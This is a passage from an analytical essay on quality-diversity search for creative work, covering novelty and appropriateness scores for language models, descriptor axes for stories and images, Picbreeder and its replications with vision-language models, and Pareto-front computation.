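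Philosophers have often read both men as generalists, who think general reasons lie behind aesthetic judgments. *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All* (2010) challenges that reading of Sibley, using a distinction from moral philosophy. Atomists think a reason counts the same way wherever it appears, while holists think it can count in favor in one context and against in another.

An atomist about stories can hope to find axes on which more is always better, while a holist has to let the best amount of a quality vary with its context. This is easy if the context is something simple like genre, since the range could be three to six jokes per page for a comedy and none or one for a tragedy. It is much harder if the right number of jokes depends on the narrator, the pace and what happened in the previous chapter. A judge could instead score "humour that suits this story", and more would be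 better on that axis. But the judge would then be doing most of the evaluation in that one score, and the axis would no longer measure a separate quality that someone could count or check.

### Language models on a novelty and appropriateness front

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, applied a two-axis model to language models. They started from the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test that asks people for ten nouns as different from each other as possible. The score is the average distance in meaning between the words. A separate model turns each word into a vector, and the distance between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, times 100. The test rewards only novelty, and with the vectors they preferred, no language model scored higher than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database.

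In the revised test, the model gets a cue word, such as "unity", and must give ten nouns that are all associated with it but differ from each other. Novelty is scored as before. Appropriateness is the average cosine between the cue and the answers, plus one, with the sum multiplied by 100. The study used 539 cues and tested 15 models released between 2022 and 2025, but not the newest ones.

The smaller models tended to give more novel answers and the larger ones more appropriate answers. Both smaller and larger models appeared on the Pareto front, and no model family ranked first on both novelty and appropriateness. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions and behave safely pushes them towards predictable answers. They present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't vary the training.

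The Pareto front alone would not have fixed the original test. Random nouns have the highest novelty, so nothing dominates them, while a list of the most obvious associations has the highest appropriateness. Heinen and Johnson's earlier study of human answers, on which the new test builds, found creative answers between these extremes. The researchers therefore required a model's answers to be, on average, clearly closer to the cue than random nouns are, and ranked the models that met this requirement by novelty. All 15 models passed at every setting tested, so the requirement excluded the random lists without separating the models.

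The ranking by novelty favours the smaller models. As a secondary measure, Nakajima and colleagues drew a line between the random lists and the obvious ones and measured how far each model lies above it. The results were mixed, with a slight advantage for the larger models. Two reasonable ways of reducing the same two marks to one number therefore tend to favour different models, which is a good argument for publishing the front as well as the ranking.

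A place on the front is still weak evidence that a model is creative. Among 15 models with random, independent scores on two axes, an average of about 3.3 would be on the front by chance. Some of the trade-off is also built into the measurements, because words that are all close to the cue can't be very far from each other. If the average cosine between the cue and the seven scored answers (the first seven valid words) is a, novelty can be at most 100 × (7 − 7a²)/6, which is 87.5 when a is 0.5 and about 60 when a is 0.7. A model near this limit would lose novelty by becoming more appropriate, whatever its training.

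The human evidence in the study is limited. Eleven people did the task, producing 99 valid lists for 70 cues. When two people answered the same cue, their lists showed no agreement in novelty (−0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and only modest agreement in appropriateness (0.34).

The choice of vectors matters too. Three ways of producing them gave similar novelty rankings of the models, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. A fourth, taken from the language model BERT, gave a ranking that didn't correlate significantly with any of the others. Nakajima and colleagues think that BERT's vectors bunch together in a few directions, which makes cosines a poor measure of the distance between them. If they are right, that is a good reason to leave BERT out, but a test for Pareto dominance wouldn't reveal the problem, because it only compares scores and doesn't check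 whether they were measured well.

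## Choosing and measuring the axes

Someone setting up a search has to decide what role a quality will play before measuring it. Originality has been an objective so far. If it were a descriptor, the search would look for the most coherent story at every level of originality, including the lowest. Originality could also be a minimum, which a story has to reach but gains nothing by exceeding. The table shows which of the six stories the search keeps when coherence stays an objective and only the role of originality changes.

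| Role of originality | Stories kept |
|---|---|
| Objective | A, B, C |
| Descriptor with five bins (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–10) | A, B, C, D, E |
| Descriptor with three bins (1–3, 4–6, 7–10) | A, B, C |
| Minimum of 4 | C |

With five bins, E survives although A beats it on both marks, because the two stories are in different bins and no longer compete. With three bins they do compete, and the survivors happen to match the Pareto front. A new story with marks of (7, 6) would end the match, because it would replace A in the top bin but would replace C on the Pareto front.

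A quality is usually a good descriptor if someone would want the best work that has very little of it. An editor may well want a good story with little dialogue, so dialogue makes a sensible descriptor. Hardly anyone wants the best unoriginal story, so originality is usually better as an objective or a minimum requirement. Qualities that a work can have too much of, such as prettiness, are also good candidates for descriptors, because the search finds the best painting at each level of prettiness and nobody has to know the right range beforehand. However, each new descriptor multiplies the number of cells in the archive.

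A search can reward variety on some axes and use others as minimum requirements. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) reward a language model for varying genre, tone and style, but only when a story passes at least two of three basic quality checks, such as having a proper ending.

### Formulas

The easiest descriptors to compute are formulas, such as a word count. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) places stories partly by sentiment, formality and reading level, all of which a short program can compute. A formula gives the same answer every time and takes almost no computing power. When a formula fails, it is usually because it measures something easier than the quality its designer had in mind.

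The type-token ratio, which measures variety by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, is a poor objective for stories. In *COIG-Writer* (2025), a study of creative writing by language models, the model with the highest ratio (0.678) won only 37% of its comparisons with a model whose ratio was 0.593. Their texts were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference in ratios. The higher-ratio model's texts often changed topic and used inconsistent terms, which adds new words without improving the story. If used as a descriptor, the ratio may fill its high-end cells with rambling stories.

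### Questions for a language model

Genre is hard to capture in a formula, but a language model can often recognise it. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduced QDAIF, a method that uses a language model to classify a story as romance or horror and takes the probabilities of the two answers as an axis. Each story needs one model call per axis, so a search that tries 2,000 stories on two axes makes 4,000 calls for these measurements alone.

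An axis from romance to horror makes sense only for stories that lie somewhere between the two. A western still gets a score on it, and may get the same middling score as a story that is half romance and half horror.

A list of labels avoids that problem. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos started from the genres of 10,634 books on the website Goodreads and removed non-fiction. They merged two genres if the books with both labels made up at least a fifth of the books with either. They also dropped labels for readerships and periods, such as "young adult". This left eight genres and "other". They treated humour as a tone, since a story in any genre can be funny, so C would count as a humorous story in some other genre rather than as a comedy. Some stories don't fit neatly under any label on a list. D, the western, would probably end up under "action/adventure", "historical" or "other", and would compete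 there with stories that an editor might consider a different kind of thing.

A model can also rate works on a scale. *AlphaContext* (2026) uses a fixed prompt to get ratings of each text on three axes.

### Axes learned from judgments of similarity

People who can't name the axis they care about can often still say which works are alike. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, turn such answers into descriptors with a method called QDHF. A ready-made network first converts each work into a long list of numbers, 512 of them in the case of an image. A person then looks at three works and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. From many such answers, QDHF learns to condense the 512 numbers into two, which become the axes. If the person chose the second work, the training penalty is

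max(0, m + d(1, 2) − d(1, 3)),

where d is the distance between two works on the new axes and m is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears once the third work is farther from the first than the second is, by at least m.

QDHF repeats the training during the search, because early works are mostly poor and the differences between them may not matter among good ones. Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, using 1,000 answers that a program derived from the position of the arm's tip. QDHF reached 77.3% of the cells, against 79.5% for a search that used the true positions as its axes. A version that learned its axes only once, from random arm poses, reached 62.7%. QDHF still reached 70.6% when a fifth of the answers were wrong.

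Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, get more information from each trio of works by asking both which two are most alike and which two are least alike. They report better results for their method, DivHF, than for QDHF, but only on simulated robots, and a program answered the questions for all 25,000 trios.

Collecting answers from people can take a long time, especially for stories. At ten seconds each, 1,000 answers about images take one person less than three hours. If each answer requires reading three 500-word stories, which takes about six minutes, 1,000 answers would take 100 hours.

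### The QDHF image experiment

Ding and colleagues also applied QDHF to Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. The search varied the noise and rated each picture's quality with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a caption. The archive had 20 × 20 cells.

DreamSim, a similarity model trained on human judgments of about 20,000 image trios, answered 10,000 questions during this search in place of people. For comparison, the researchers generated 2,000 images per prompt from random noise and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. They report that QDHF also generated 2,000 images per prompt, but the 200 rounds of five images they describe would produce only 1,000.

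The table gives the results for 100 simple prompts, such as "an image of a bear in a national park".

| Measure | Random images, best 400 | QDHF |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Average distance between images (DreamSim) | 0.405 | 0.517 |
| People who found the set more diverse | 24.8% | 66.7% |
| People who preferred the set | 31.9% | 58.4% |

The axes were learned from DreamSim, which was also used to measure the distances, so the second row is weak evidence. The user study is a better check. For each prompt, 50 people compared two grids of 16 images without knowing which method had made each grid.

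However, the baseline grids showed the random images with the highest CLIP scores, while the QDHF grids showed images sampled evenly from across the archive. Some of the difference in variety may therefore come from how the researchers picked the 16 images. A fairer baseline would have picked 16 varied images from the same 2,000. The researchers also didn't try any other axes on images, so the experiment doesn't show that learned axes work better than hand-written ones.

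Learned axes have no names, and a single axis can mix several qualities. In the bear pictures, the bear shrank along one axis while water replaced the land. For "an image of urban downtown", QDHF found day and night scenes but little other visible variety, and Ding and colleagues suspect that DreamSim doesn't generalise well to cityscapes. People also didn't always prefer the more varied images. For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people found QDHF's images more diverse, but more than half preferred the baseline.

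### Naming the aspect

QDHF's question doesn't specify in what respect the works should be alike, and later research suggests that this is a serious weakness. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two sets of four images was more diverse. People gave the intended answer 30.0% of the time when the question named no aspect, and 82.5% when it did. The 30.0% is low partly because they weren't told which kind of variation counted, but people answering QDHF's question aren't told either. With sets of eight, people gave the intended answer only 53.3% of the time when the question named the aspect, and 77.9% when they were also asked to count the different versions first.

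For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million votes on which of three images was the odd one out in a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. DreamSim, which gives the same answer whatever the aspect, matched a person's vote 50.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models they tested, reached 58.4%, and a model trained on the votes reached 64.7%.

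A search could use the new model to learn one axis for lighting and another for pose, which would also give the axes names. *T-DIG* (2026) already uses it to measure how much a set of images varies along a requested axis. The model still fails to separate some aspects. When comparing images by number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things.

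### Axes learned without labels

AURORA, which Cully introduced in 2019, finds descriptors without asking people any questions. It typically trains a network to compress the data about each candidate into a few numbers and then reconstruct the data from them. AURORA uses these numbers, which retain whatever helps most with the reconstruction, as descriptors. This requires only computing time, but the largest differences between works may not be ones that anybody cares about. Among photographs, for example, the main axis might be brightness.

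On the robot arm, the best version of AURORA reached 63.2% of the cells, compared with 77.3% for QDHF. QDHF had an advantage in this comparison because its simulated answers came from the same positions that defined the cells, and AURORA had no access to those answers.

Adapting AURORA to text would take substantial work, so Guo and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Instead, they convert each story into a vector with a ready-made language model, then reduce the vector to two numbers, which serve as the axes. They fit the reduction step once, on 1,000 reference texts, so the axes don't shift during the search.

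Vectors like these can miss qualities that readers would notice. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained one version of their model to increase the distance between its stories' vectors, and the average distance rose from 0.125 to 0.230. A set of ten stories covered 32% of the genres, up from 21%, but coverage of tones barely changed, from 60% to 62%, and coverage of styles stayed at 54%.

### Axes proposed by a language model

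A language model can also suggest the axes. Someone describes the kind of work, asks the model how examples could differ, and prunes the list. Albuquerque and colleagues obtained pairs such as "apple, color" this way and removed five that people might find hard to categorise, including "food, cuisine". In their image study, Wang and colleagues dropped any proposed aspect for which at least three of five people answered "can't tell".

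Asking the model for axes takes little effort, so most of the work is in pruning the list. The list may omit axes the model doesn't notice, and pruning can't restore them. A plausible axis may also not help the search. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports that it is easy to get descriptors that seem relevant, but hard to find one that both drives exploration and gives useful variety. The method therefore explores a limited range of candidate descriptors in sequence. An editor could do the same with a few short trial searches.

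### Dividing the axes into cells

When the axes are labels, each combination of labels is a cell, so nine genres, three tones and three styles make 81 cells. Numerical axes have to be divided into bins. The simplest choice is bins of equal width, which *AlphaContext* uses for its ratings.

Bins of equal width work badly for a model's answer probabilities. A model may be almost certain about most stories, so the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. A ghost story with a love affair might get a 0.93 probability of horror, and a pure horror story 0.999. With ten equal bins, the two stories would compete for the same cell while the middle bins stayed nearly empty. QDAIF uses bins that are narrower towards the ends. When the researchers read the texts, these bins matched the differences they perceived better than equal bins did.

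Another option is to set the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of stories from a trial sample. But those bins reflect what the generator usually writes, and stories in neighbouring bins may seem identical to a reader. With any method, reading a few stories from either side of each boundary can show whether the difference is noticeable.

Grids also grow quickly as axes are added. Five axes with ten bins each make 100,000 cells. Centroid-based cells avoid this by fixing the number of cells in advance. The k-means clustering algorithm places that many centre points among the descriptors of a reference sample, and each new work belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. Guo and colleagues use 512 cells for stories on five axes. Their method can also add a centre when a story is far from all existing centres.

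These cells are harder to explain to an editor than a cell labelled "sombre western". They also depend on the scale of each axis, because an axis that runs from 0 to 100 will affect the distances the algorithm calculates far more than one that runs from 0 to 1.

### Checks before the search

The first check is whether people agree on the labels. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had people label 100 stories and compared their labels with those of the language model judge.

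| Label | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Style | 89.3% | 91.7% |

The last column compares the judge with the people's combined answer, which is more stable than any one person's, so the judge may do less well than a person even though the two seem about equal. Errors also add up across the three labels. If they are independent, the judge puts only 62% of stories in the cell that people would choose (0.827 × 0.817 × 0.917).

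Raw percentage agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If 80% of the stories were sombre and the other two tones had 10% each, two people labelling at random in those proportions would still agree 66% of the time. Even good agreement on a random sample doesn't guarantee good labels in the archive, because a search can find and keep stories that the judge mislabels.

The next check is whether the axes overlap. If nearly all romances end happily and nearly all horror stories end badly, a grid of genre against ending will fill mainly along its diagonal. Guo and colleagues measured the overlap between their formulas and their vector-based axes on a scale from 0, where knowing one doesn't help predict the other, to 1, where one determines the other. For stories, the overlap was only 0.11. But low overlap doesn't show that an axis is useful, since an axis of random numbers would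 score 0. Guo and colleagues tested whether both groups of axes helped the search, but on computer code rather than stories.

Finally, some cells may be impossible to fill. Even with the true axes, the robot arm search left about a fifth of its cells empty. If the grid fits tightly around the arm's reach, this is close to the best possible result, because a circle covers only 78.5% of the square around it. In a maze with walls, the search with the true axes filled 52.7% of its cells.

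For creative work, an editor can ask a writer to attempt a few of the empty cells. A writer can produce a tragic romance, so if that cell is empty, the problem is in the generator or the search. Nobody can write a 300-word haiku, so the editor should remove that cell before calculating what share of the archive the search has filled.

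## Whether any fixed axes can capture creative value

Suppose somebody submits a seventh story, a western told entirely through shopping lists, and the judge gives it 7 for originality and 0 for coherence. Story A dominates it, and in a genre-by-genre search D keeps the western slot because its total is 8 and the new story's is 7. Suppose also that ten years later, shopping-list stories are a popular form with their own standards, and critics consider this one the first good example. The search discarded it even though the judge correctly applied the standards of the time.

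Important works often change what counts as good, so axes fixed before a search may reflect only older standards. Adding more axes doesn't obviously help, because the missing one is a quality that readers learned to look for from the work itself. An originality axis helps a little, but a judge can only measure how far a story differs from earlier ones in ways the judge already notices. If the search discards a story because the axes miss its value, it also loses any stories it could have developed from that one.

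This is harder to handle than jokes that suit a comedy but ruin a tragedy. A good enough judge could judge those jokes correctly at the time, but the standard that would favour the story doesn't exist yet.

### Exploring a space and transforming it

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as many poetic images do. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an established way of thinking. Her earlier article *Creativity and artificial intelligence* notes that the results can be unexpected, yet people see at once that they follow the rules of the style. Transformational creativity changes one or more dimensions of that space of ideas, so that structures can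 arise that were impossible before.

Filling a grid looks like what Boden calls exploratory creativity, because a search that finds a good tragic romance has filled a cell in a grid whose axes someone had already chosen. Boden thinks AI can also model her other two kinds, combinational and transformational creativity, so she doesn't conclude that computers are limited to exploration.

The axes of a search also differ from Boden's space. The generator determines which works can turn up, and the axes determine which of those the search keeps. A grid of length against share of dialogue has a cell for every story, including one made of shopping lists. The old standards are mainly in the quality score, so the objection is much stronger against fixed objectives than against fixed descriptors.

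Changes in standards also matter less to some users than to others. An editor who needs a varied anthology for next spring wants stories that are good by current standards and can reasonably ignore readers ten years from now.

### The case against fixed objectives

Stanley and Lehman's stepping-stone argument applies even when standards stay the same and everyone agrees on the goal. Their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* extends it well beyond mazes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites the book for the claim that people often invented the stepping stones to major technologies without those technologies in mind. *Accelerating Evolutionary Design Exploration with Predictive and Generative Models* (Gaier, 2020) gives the example of the microwave oven, which came out of experiments with magnetrons at a defence contractor,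 although a panel scoring early magnetrons as kitchen equipment would have rejected them.

Woolley and Stanley (2011) conclude in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that a more accurate objective can make the search worse. If the intermediate works look nothing like the final one, a more accurate measure of resemblance will reject them more reliably.

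Boden's distinction and Stanley and Lehman's argument need different evidence. To show that fixed axes miss transformational work, a study would have to test how a judge that knows only the work up to some date ranks later works that changed the standard. A study can test Stanley and Lehman's claim by picking a work that people already like and comparing ways of reaching it. Most of the experiments on Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures, make this second kind of comparison.

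### How Picbreeder worked

A Picbreeder user saw 15 images and selected one or more as parents. The site then produced 15 new images by altering or combining the parents, and the user selected again. Users could publish an image they liked, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. Some users arrived with a goal, but the community had no shared goal. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley puts the number of users at over 1,000. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 9,758 images published between 2008 and about 2016. The mean session lasted 22 generations and the median was 11.

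A small neural network draws each image one pixel at a time, taking the pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returning a shade or colour. The neurons use functions such as a sine wave, which repeats, or a bell curve, which is symmetric. An algorithm called NEAT starts with very simple networks, then changes their connection weights and adds neurons and connections. Later images can therefore build on a symmetry that appeared early.

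One of the best-known results, a skull, took 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who selected them were not looking for a skull. The ancestors of a car image included a face, an eye and a frog. Woolley and Stanley report that users who wanted a particular image often found the site frustrating, while novices without one in mind frequently found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations.

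### Trying to reach the same images on purpose

Woolley and Stanley took six Picbreeder images and made each one the target of an automatic search. They used Picbreeder's own software and kept its settings where they could, but replaced the user with a score for how closely an image's pixels matched the target. Each generation had 150 images instead of 15, and a run could last up to 30,000 generations. They made 20 runs per target.

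| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

Even when the search succeeded, the new networks for the simple pattern and the crescent had about three times as many functions as the originals. Woolley and Stanley think that scoring resemblance rewards piecemeal fixes, each of which adds a bit of structure to the network to correct one part of the picture.

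The scoring formula did work on an easier version of the task. When the researchers supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and left only five weights to tune, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because the skull's figure of 74 generations includes only its own ancestors. Multiplying 9,758 published images by 22 generations and 15 images per generation gives an estimate of about 3.2 million images seen by Picbreeder's users, excluding sessions that led to no publication. A full automatic run produced 4.5 million. The researchers also chose the skull after somebody had found it, and they admit that breeding it again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person.

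The experiment is therefore good evidence that aiming at the skull fails, but it doesn't show that someone who wants a skull should stop aiming at it, because people who weren't aiming at it produced a large collection of other things. Woolley and Stanley reply that this collection is the real result, and that nature never evolved the same organism twice either. Their reply is fair for someone who wants a set of interesting works, but it isn't much help to someone commissioned to make a specific one.

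In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the problem of matching images from Picbreeder, this time using MAP-Elites, which lets an image that looks nothing like the target hold its own cell and have descendants. They report that it far outperformed objective-based search. The paper is only two pages long and Gaier's thesis calls the work preliminary, so it deserves limited weight. It is still some evidence against rejecting all fixed axes, because a search with a fixed target did much better once it also kept different kinds of image.

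In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney kept the single target but improved almost every other part of the search. They measured similarity with a trained network that matches human perception better than pixel comparison does. They also gave the image networks extra inputs for fine detail and tuned the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the error. On five images, four of them from Picbreeder, average similarity rose from 0.44 for ordinary NEAT to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match.

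Ordinary NEAT produced blurry images with a pixel-based measure but usually found the right general shape with the perceptual measure. This counts somewhat against Woolley and Stanley's view that improving the measure is misguided. A perceptual measure may give credit for a vaguely skull-like shape even when its pixels are in the wrong places.

### A perfect copy with a different inside

Gradient descent on its own can reproduce the images almost exactly. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's evolved network into a conventional layered one that performs the same computation. They then randomized its weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull. It learned the image, and similar networks learned a butterfly and an apple. Networks with one standard activation function also learned the images. But all three attempts to train the skull's original irregular architecture got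 stuck.

A fixed objective can thus reach the skull if the finished image is already available, since the training needed the correct colour of every pixel. Nobody has that information for a work that doesn't exist yet.

The copies also differ from the originals internally. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer, and the rest of the picture builds on it. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem. The trained skull network builds the two sides separately and makes them match only at the last layer. Changing its weights distorts the picture in ways unrelated to skulls. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation", meaning the network encodes one idea in several disconnected pieces and mixes it with unrelated ideas.

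They chose the examples of weight changes to show both kinds of network at their best, and published all of them. Changing weights in random combinations gave the same contrast. They also say that *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) found well-organised networks to be common on Picbreeder, so the skull doesn't seem to be a lucky exception.

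This matters to a search, though not to someone who only wants the picture, because the search makes its next candidates by changing a few weights. Such changes to the evolved skull produce other skulls and faces, while similar changes to the copy produce mostly noise.

It is less clear whether the missing objective explains the difference. The evolved networks also grew from small ones, and people selected them at every step, whereas gradient descent started with a full-sized network. Kumar and colleagues accept that other ways of using gradient descent might give better-organised networks.

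### Language models in place of the users

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. At the start of a session, the model sees 100 images from the shared archive and either picks one to breed from or starts from scratch. It then selects parents from 15 images per generation, and after 20 generations it publishes one image with a title. The researchers fixed the session length because models that could stop at any time published near-duplicates in quick succession. Separate copies of the model rate the archive, and the highest-rated images are among those shown in later sessions.

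Most experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 sessions per run and six runs per setting. The researchers replaced some of the model's selections with random ones, changed how many earlier steps it could see, and gave sessions different personalities from a pool of up to 1,000. One personality acts like "a bored teenager trying to break the system boundaries".

They measured each archive in four ways:

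- Noun recall takes 1,824 nouns for things that a picture could show and measures how close the best image in the archive comes to each.
- Visual coverage picks 100 images that are as different as possible and finds how large a circle around each is needed to take in the whole archive. A larger radius means more variety.
- Caption coverage does the same with one-sentence descriptions of the images.
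- Tree balance measures how evenly the family tree of the images branches.

| Archive | Noun recall | Visual coverage | Caption coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Every choice random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, default settings (sees one earlier step) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
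| Model, all selections within sessions random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, ten earlier steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Model, full session and a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

With default settings, the model closed most of the gap between random and human noun recall, but its archive was hardly more varied than the random one. It kept returning to the same subjects, publishing dozens of minor variations on a fox or a fishbone. Some random selection increased variety with little downside, but too much made the images harder to recognise. When the model could see ten earlier steps, several runs filled up with almost photorealistic soda cans seen from above. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro and tended towards mushrooms. Newer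 models may behave differently.

Personalities increased variety the most, but only in large numbers. With ten, each tended to fill one area of the archive. One, whose prompt mentioned the dry red of terracotta clay, produced many nearly identical reddish squares. With 1,000, caption coverage matched that of the human archive, but 10% to 20% of the images were busy, uninterpretable patterns that rarely appeared at other settings. Earle and colleagues suspect that the captioning model gives these patterns misleadingly different descriptions.

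They still judge the human archive "more evocative and diverse", with sharper images and bolder steps from one to the next. They report no blind comparison, so this is the opinion of people who knew which archive was which. I still trust it over the caption score, because anyone can look at the patterns and see that they don't show a rich variety of subjects. The measures were fixed axes chosen to capture what makes the human archive special, and a set of noisy images did well on one of them.

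The replication also had a goal. Earle and colleagues describe agents without explicit objectives, but their appendix shows that they instructed the model to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. This goal is broad but close to what noun recall measures, and Picbreeder's community had no such instruction.

A model bred one skull image in a search with a broad goal. Changing the weights of the network that draws the skull alters the picture fairly smoothly and mostly leaves it a skull, though no single weight neatly controls the mouth or an eye. This network is still more orderly than the copy produced by gradient descent, which suggests that growing a network step by step may account for some of the order.

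Picbreeder and its replication provide little evidence about transformational creativity. People like the skull, the butterfly and the car because they recognise them, and they could see that these images were good by existing standards. The experiments support Stanley and Lehman's point about how to reach good works, but the evidence that fixed axes miss works that change the standard still comes mostly from the history of art.

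### Descriptors that only spread the search

A defender of fixed axes can reply that descriptors don't have to capture value. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) explains that quality-diversity methods originally maintained variety along dimensions separate from the score so that a misleading score couldn't trap the search.

This has the best experimental support of the replies to the objection. In the preliminary MAP-Elites result, different kinds of image survived and helped the search, even though the same score misled the ordinary search. The language models give indirect support. They had no descriptors and still got stuck on foxes and soda cans, so removing the axes doesn't make a search open-ended if the judge favors a narrow range of work.

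But a score still determines which work is kept in each cell. The shopping-list western loses to D because both are westerns and D scores higher. It would survive if the judge labelled it "other" and that cell were empty. Descriptors protect an unusual work only if they happen to separate it from better-scoring conventional ones. Adding a catch-all cell, or keeping several works in each cell, is an easy way to reduce the risk of losing it.

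### People at the end, or along the way

Letting a computer run the search and having people choose from the results works only if those results still include the good work. People can recognise a good work that no axis describes, but they could not have chosen the skull if the search had discarded the crescent and the dish that led to it.

In Earle and colleagues' experiment with random selections, the model chose where each session started but not the selections within it. Noun recall fell from 0.087 to 0.082, close to the random baseline, while variety barely changed. The judge in that test was a model rather than a person, but the result suggests that selection during the search contributes much to making images recognisable.

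*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a compromise in which a person steers the search by selecting candidates and novelty search does some of the exploring. People get tired, however, so Picbreeder spread the work over many users. Using a model instead of people costs around $10,000 for a run of about 10,000 images with full session memory.

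### Changing the axes during the run

An editor who notices that shopping-list stories are interesting could also add an axis for them halfway through the search. *Inspiration-Triggered Search* (2016) proposes search without a fixed objective function, modelled on how Picbreeder's users behaved. Picbreeder is probably the best example of a search whose standards change along the way, because each new user could pursue something different from the last. But its users also selected every generation by eye, so its success doesn't show how much the changes of direction contributed.

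QDHF, which learns its axes from judgments of similarity, did better on the robot arm when it relearned them during the search. But the arm had a correct set of axes to approach, and the objection concerns works for which no correct set exists yet. Revising the axes is therefore a sensible precaution, but these experiments don't show that it would catch a work that changes the standard.

Somebody also has to notice that the axes need changing, which is hard if the search has deleted the stories it rejected. Text takes up little space, so an editor can store every rejected story and rescore them all under the new axes. The shopping-list western would then get its slot back, but the stories that might have descended from it would still have to be written.

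## Computing a Pareto front

The usual shortcut for computing a Pareto front is to score the works by a weighted sum of the objectives, using many different sets of weights, and collect the winner for each set. If all the weights are positive, every winner is undominated, because a work that dominated it would have a higher score. However, an undominated work may not win under any weights. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), weighted sums can reach the whole front if it is convex, meaning roughly that it has no dents, but fronts in many applications are not convex.

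Story C (5, 5) sits in such a dent, below the straight line from story A (9, 2) to story B (2, 9) on a plot of the marks, so no weighted sum of the marks picks it. If the weight on originality is w, A scores 2 + 7w and B scores 9 − 7w. These scores average 5.5 for any w, so the better of them is always at least 5.5, while C always scores 5.

A weighted sum can miss far more than one work. In *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2024) consider a rectangular field that should have as much area and as little fence as possible. The front consists of squares of every size. With equal weights on area and fence, the square with sides of 2 scores worst, and the score improves as the sides get longer or shorter. The weighted sum therefore picks either the largest or the smallest field allowed, never one in between. It picks the largest if the land allows sides of up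 to 10, and the smallest if it allows only 3.

The scale used for the marks also affects whether a work sits in a dent in the front. The table shows the scores of A, B and C under four rules that treat both axes alike.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the marks | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 | A and B tie |
| Sum of their square roots | 4.41 | 4.41 | 4.47 | C |
| Product of the marks | 18 | 18 | 25 | C |
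| Largest shortfall from (9, 9), lower is better | 7 | 7 | 4 | C |

Taking square roots of the scores gives less credit for each additional point, so a 9 no longer makes up for a 2. The plain average gives the step from 8 to 9 the same weight as the step from 2 to 3. An editor who has no reason to think those steps are worth the same has no reason to trust the plain average's result for C.

### Scoring the largest shortfall

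The last rule in the table starts from an ideal point, here (9, 9), which combines the best mark on each axis. A matches the ideal in originality but falls 7 short in coherence, so its largest shortfall is 7. C falls 4 short on both axes.

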